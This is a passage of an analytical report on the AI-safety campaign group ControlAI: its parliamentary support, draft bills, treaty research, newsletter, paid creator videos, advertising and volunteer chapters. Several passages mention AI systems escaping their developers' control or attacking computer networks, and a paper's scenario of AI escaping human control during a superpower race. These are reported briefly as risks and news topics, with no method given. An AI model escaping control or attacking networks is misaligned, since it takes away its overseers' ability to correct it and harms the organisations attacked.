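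The comparison is not neutral, because lgonza has ties to ControlAI, and its conclusion depends on judgement calls. lgonza and a co-author chose which campaigns to include, aiming for variety among well-known and fairly successful ones. They also judged how demanding each request was and how new each issue was, and these judgements help ControlAI. For example, they rate support for ControlAI's statement as a "high" commitment, although the statement asks the government to do something it has already promised.

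ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, its closest match. Zero Hour gained the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, a rate of about 94 a year. But ControlAI had about three people working on parliament, and Zero Hour had one or two. For each year of parliamentary staff time, ControlAI gained about 31 supporters and Zero Hour between 22 and 45, which gives little support to the claim that ControlAI was exceptionally efficient.

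Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs, and it began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. Very few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started, so it is impressive that ControlAI matched Zero Hour's efficiency.

The People's Pledge won over MPs faster than ControlAI did, gaining the support of 87 in about a year. Only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs. A similar number were peers, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

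lgonza's estimate that ControlAI's supporters make up 8.9% of all parliamentarians also looks too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the size of the Commons and Lords together, without the devolved legislatures. Counting only supporters at Westminster gives between 6% and 7%.

lgonza also looked at ministers, who matter more to government policy than backbenchers do. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, the industry had 314 and ControlAI none. lgonza admits that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers. Still, ControlAI's access is best where the power to change policy is weakest. Its briefing for the Prime Minister's office is the main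 exception.

### From signatures to bills

The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, which Miotti and colleagues credit to ControlAI's work. A debate puts the subject on the record without committing the government to anything.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's cyber security bill. ControlAI helped him draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. It would not ban superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

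Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that Sobel introduced a full ban on 8 September. His Artificial Superintelligence Bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Three days later, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

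The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the campaign statement. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so if most of the letter's signatories came from that group, roughly three quarters of it had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November.

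In Canada, Buteau's meetings have contributed to a series of hearings. ControlAI's staff have appeared before four parliamentary committees, and others have also testified, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI.

ControlAI's role in American legislation is much less clear. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It was probably not the first such bill, because Perrigo had reported two weeks earlier that a US bill sought a ban. There is no known record of ControlAI helping to write either bill. Its staff had briefed 18 members of Congress by April and may have influenced some of them, but other groups were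 making similar arguments.

The Sanders and Casar bill may also be politically awkward for ControlAI, which calls its American work strictly non-partisan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as leading progressives. ControlAI had advertised for someone in Washington who could win over Republicans, which becomes harder if Republicans come to see a ban as a progressive cause.

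## The staff who research, write and reach the public

Staff who brief lawmakers need concrete proposals to show them, and it helps if voters have already written to the same offices. Tolga Bilge, Adam Shimi and Alex Amadori do policy research. Max Winga works on public communications, Grace Gonzales on media and Max Salmon on campaigns. Sophie Toura runs operations.

Their job titles are only a rough guide to what they do. ControlAI's older team page lists Winga as a policy analyst, but in his biography on Reletter, a directory of newsletters, he says he works on public communications and outreach to video creators. He graduated in engineering physics in 2024 and did AI safety research at Conjecture, so he should be able to answer a science channel's technical questions himself.

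Bilge is a policy researcher who also writes for ControlAI's newsletter. On his Bluesky profile, Bilge (2025) lists two other projects, AI Treaty and TAISC, and calls himself a superforecaster, a term for someone with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. Amadori, a former AI researcher at Conjecture, also does research and argues publicly. Shimi co-wrote *The Compendium* for general readers.

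Toura and Salmon have more distinct roles. Toura is Operations Lead and Salmon is Campaigns Strategist, and neither is listed as a newsletter writer.

### Research for lawmakers

ControlAI's researchers write mainly for people who might turn a proposal into law. Miotti and colleagues want staff to be able to show a lawmaker a legal definition of superintelligence, an outline of an international agreement, or a bill that would carry out one country's part of it. They expect negotiators to change the details, but a draft shows that a ban can be put into legal language and gives critics specific text to criticize. Each new country adds work because legal traditions and constitutional limits differ, and ControlAI needs parliamentary lawyers to help with drafting.

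The broadest of these proposals is *A Narrow Path*. Miotti, Dave Kasten and Bilge (2024) signed the post that announced it. They take the risk of extinction as given and look for a response that would hold for at least 20 years. *A Narrow Path* has three phases:

1. Countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
2. International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development.
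3. Scientists learn to measure intelligence properly and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can build transformative AI and keep control of it.

The first phase would be hard to achieve without the countries that lead in AI, so ControlAI's later research is about what other countries could do if the leading ones refuse.

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and his co-authors assume that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest. Its lead will then grow until it can overpower everyone else. They expect a race between superpowers to end with one side dominant, with AI escaping human control, or with a war that the losing side starts before its rival can overpower it. Middle powers, meaning countries too weak to win the race or to stop it alone, could only ally with a superpower and hope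 that it respects them afterwards, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

This argument depends heavily on the lead continuing to grow. In *The Three Filters*, an essay that he says gives his personal views, Amadori expects governments to steal or sabotage each other's superintelligence projects. If theft is feasible, a country that has fallen behind may be able to catch up, so the leader's advantage is less secure than the model assumes. But this could also make the race more dangerous, because neither side could safely slow down.

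The follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a treaty that could start without the US or China. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call it "our paper", and a summary of it also appears under eva b's account on LessWrong, so there was probably at least one more author. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would together impose the same penalties, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. Acting together would make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the group. For the inspection rules, the paper refers to existing proposals, such as one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

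The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The population condition looks much harder to meet for the countries where ControlAI is concentrating its work. The G7 without the US produces a little under a fifth of world output but has only about 5% of the world's people. Even with the rest of the EU, its share of the population would be below 10%. The coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The extra $5 million for advocates outside the G7 may therefore matter more to this treaty than its small share of ControlAI's planned budget suggests.

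The paper also says that members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases, on the grounds that sufficiently dangerous AI research is equivalent to an armed attack. Many governments would probably dispute that reading of international law. The paper acknowledges that its plan depends on timing, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may accept even total economic isolation. A citizen who signs a short call for a ban may not realise that enforcing it could involve embargoes or force.

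In *The Three Filters*, Amadori applies the same reasoning to other plans for surviving superintelligence. He argues that a plan must prevent a war between nuclear powers, an AI that kills everyone, and permanent rule by whoever controls the AI, and he thinks most plans fail to prevent at least one of these. He also argues that all research on making AI safe ends up making it more capable, because engineers can measure capability more easily than safety. Many safety researchers would reject so general a claim. Amadori prefers a ban, though he expects it to delay the problem by decades rather than solve it permanently.

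Amadori also defends ControlAI's leaders online. He says critics begin with sweeping charges of deception and, when challenged, move to smaller complaints, such as the deepfake campaign or a private call in 2023 in which Alfour asked LessWrong's moderators to act on two comments. Amadori was not on the call and had not asked those involved about it. He argues that the call matters little compared with Alfour's public record of speaking about extinction.

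### The newsletter and the press

ControlAI publishes a free weekly newsletter. Reletter counts 167 issues and lists Bilge, Winga, Amadori, Miotti, Leahy and Alfour among the writers. ControlAI has also published a growing list of cases in which AI companies said one thing and did the opposite. Bilge shared the second instalment, "Artificial Guarantees 2: Judgment Day", in 2025.

Recent issues have mostly covered AI systems that attack computer networks or escape their developers' control. These stories concern present-day AI, while ControlAI's campaign is about superintelligence. They can make loss of control easier to imagine, but only if readers can tell an AI acting on its own from a person misusing one. The word "rogue" in the headline "Rogue AI Agents Attack Indian Organizations" does not describe all of the attacks, since according to the article's opening lines, some came from cybercriminals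 who used AI deliberately.

By April 2026, Miotti and colleagues had counted 22 media publications that resulted from ControlAI's work, up from 18 at the end of January. They included some in TIME and The Guardian. The count measures output rather than impact, since nobody can know how many journalists would have covered the subject anyway.

ControlAI sees journalists and video creators as people whom others trust to tell them which issues matter. With $50 million a year, it would extend its outreach to academics, religious leaders, authors and company heads outside technology. One team would cover all these groups, but only in English-speaking countries.

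### Working with video creators

ControlAI reaches far more people through other people's video channels than through its own. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report from April that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, put the total views of videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 at just over 8,000. One paid collaboration in 2025 had 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

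ControlAI had completed 14 collaborations with creators by April 2026, some paid and some free, the same number as in January. In January it put the creators' combined audience at more than 20 million subscribers. The number of different people is smaller because many subscribe to several channels.

*RA x ControlAI video*, a post by the animation channel Rational Animations, describes how one of these collaborations worked. Arthur Frost, a writer for the channel, wrote the script with Miotti, adapting the main points of *The Compendium*. ControlAI then commented on several rounds of drafts. The video traces rising AI ability from the chatbots of 2019 to systems far beyond human control, and ends with an appeal for viewers to support ControlAI.

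One commenter wanted a general explanation of what viewers could do instead. The commenter worried that people who trusted the channel would follow ControlAI into something like the deepfake campaign and feel taken advantage of. A member of the video team agreed that a general ending would have aged better.

Other viewers found mistakes. The script suggested that basic principles of computation show that a large enough AI can do any intellectual task a human can, while the screen showed the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any of a very broad class of functions. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, or that the network will cope with new situations. A big enough table of stored answers can also approximate functions. The team member later accepted the criticism and called the error an honest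 mistake, although the script's main author disagreed. The video also said that the founders of every top AI company had spoken out about extinction, but a viewer pointed out that the founder of China's DeepSeek had made no known statement. The team had written the line before DeepSeek became prominent. ControlAI had given several rounds of feedback without correcting either passage.

Paid videos also raise the question of whether viewers know who is paying. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, a group that supports the AI industry, paid influencers to promote its views as part of a campaign. Many influencers do not always disclose such payments, so their followers may not recognise a political message as advertising. The same question applies to campaigners on the other side, but there is no known complaint that ControlAI has hidden a payment. Rational Animations announced its partnership,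 and Green has commented publicly on his paid work. ControlAI could make checking easier by listing which of the 14 collaborations it paid for.

Miotti has defended outreach to creators by saying that the public knows too little about the danger and gets much of its information from creators. He was explaining why ControlAI works with them and did not address disclosure.

Green told the Post that he takes a range of opinions seriously but leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". This suggests that ControlAI paid for access to his audience without requiring him to share its view, though some viewers may still take a sponsored episode as a sign that he does.

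### Advertising and messages to lawmakers

ControlAI also buys advertisements. Miotti and colleagues estimate that its messages have had about 200 million impressions, paid and unpaid. An impression is one showing of a message, so a person who sees it ten times counts ten times.

They want to raise the total to about 2 billion a year in the US. YouTube advertising costs around $9 per thousand impressions, but the price ranges from roughly $3 to $23, so the planned $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions. At the low end, each American adult would see about three advertisements. They would rather reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each, because they think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it.

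The same prices are a rough benchmark for the creator deals. At $9 per thousand, 1.8 million impressions would cost about $16,000. Someone who watches a whole SciShow episode probably learns more than someone who sees a short advertisement, so a creator could charge much more than that and still be worth the money.

Repeating the message may not be enough. The Post report cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public worries less about existential risk from AI than about job losses and harm to relationships. Miotti and colleagues think most people have not heard the case for existential risk, but more advertisements will help less if many have heard it and found it far-fetched.

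ControlAI asks people who respond to write to or call their lawmakers, and its website has a tool for doing so. It published these figures:

| Measure | End of January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Email subscribers | No known figure | 180,000 |
| People who contacted lawmakers | More than 30,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Messages sent | More than 160,000 | More than 200,000 |

The number of people who sent messages is more informative than the number of messages, because by April the average sender had sent between six and seven. An American has two senators and one representative, so writing to all three twice would produce six messages. Most of the growth in messages since January probably came from people who had written before.

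About 2% of subscribers act when ControlAI emails them a request of this kind, or about 3,600 people from a list of 180,000. Miotti and colleagues hope to have 2 million supporters within a year of reaching a $50 million budget, and they think it is safe to assume that the action rate would not fall tenfold. If it stayed at 2%, 40,000 people would act on each request. But their assumption also allows a rate just above 0.2%, at which only about 4,000 would act, hardly more than now. For the larger list to make much difference, the rate must stay well above 0.2%, which may be harder if later subscribers are less committed than the first ones.

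ControlAI also writes material for other groups' supporters, including the text of 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps Americans phone their representatives about a bipartisan bill. The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, to report serious incidents and to submit systems for testing before release, but it would not ban superintelligence. ControlAI says it does not support policies that fail to deal with extinction risk, so it presumably sees a shutdown requirement as a step towards doing so. The same staff warn elsewhere that half-measures can take the place of a ban.

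### Chapters and volunteers

ControlAI is setting up local groups in the US called Citizens Chapters. Members meet people nearby who share their concern, try to raise public awareness, and meet their federal representatives to explain extinction risk. Anyone can apply to lead a group through Microcommit, a service that gives supporters small tasks. In April 2026 about 2,000 supporters were willing to spend five minutes a week on such tasks, but only dozens had attended trial events in person.

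Unlike an advocate in Washington, volunteers can speak to a member of Congress as constituents, whose votes the member needs. They can also keep in touch with a local office for years at little cost. Paid staff have the time to follow a bill, answer detailed questions and compare what works in different offices.

The groups will still need staff. ControlAI wants to vet and coach local leaders, pay for events, help groups set up websites and legal entities, and write scripts for contacting lawmakers. In April it said it did not yet have the capacity to organise its supporters properly. Training will matter more as volunteers begin to give briefings, because ControlAI expects its paid advisors to keep to agreed messages but has much less control over what volunteers say.

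lgonza estimates that constituents' emails led directly to very few of the signatures in Britain, which is a reason for caution about written messages. A meeting with a few well-prepared constituents may be more persuasive than an email, but the American groups are too new to tell.
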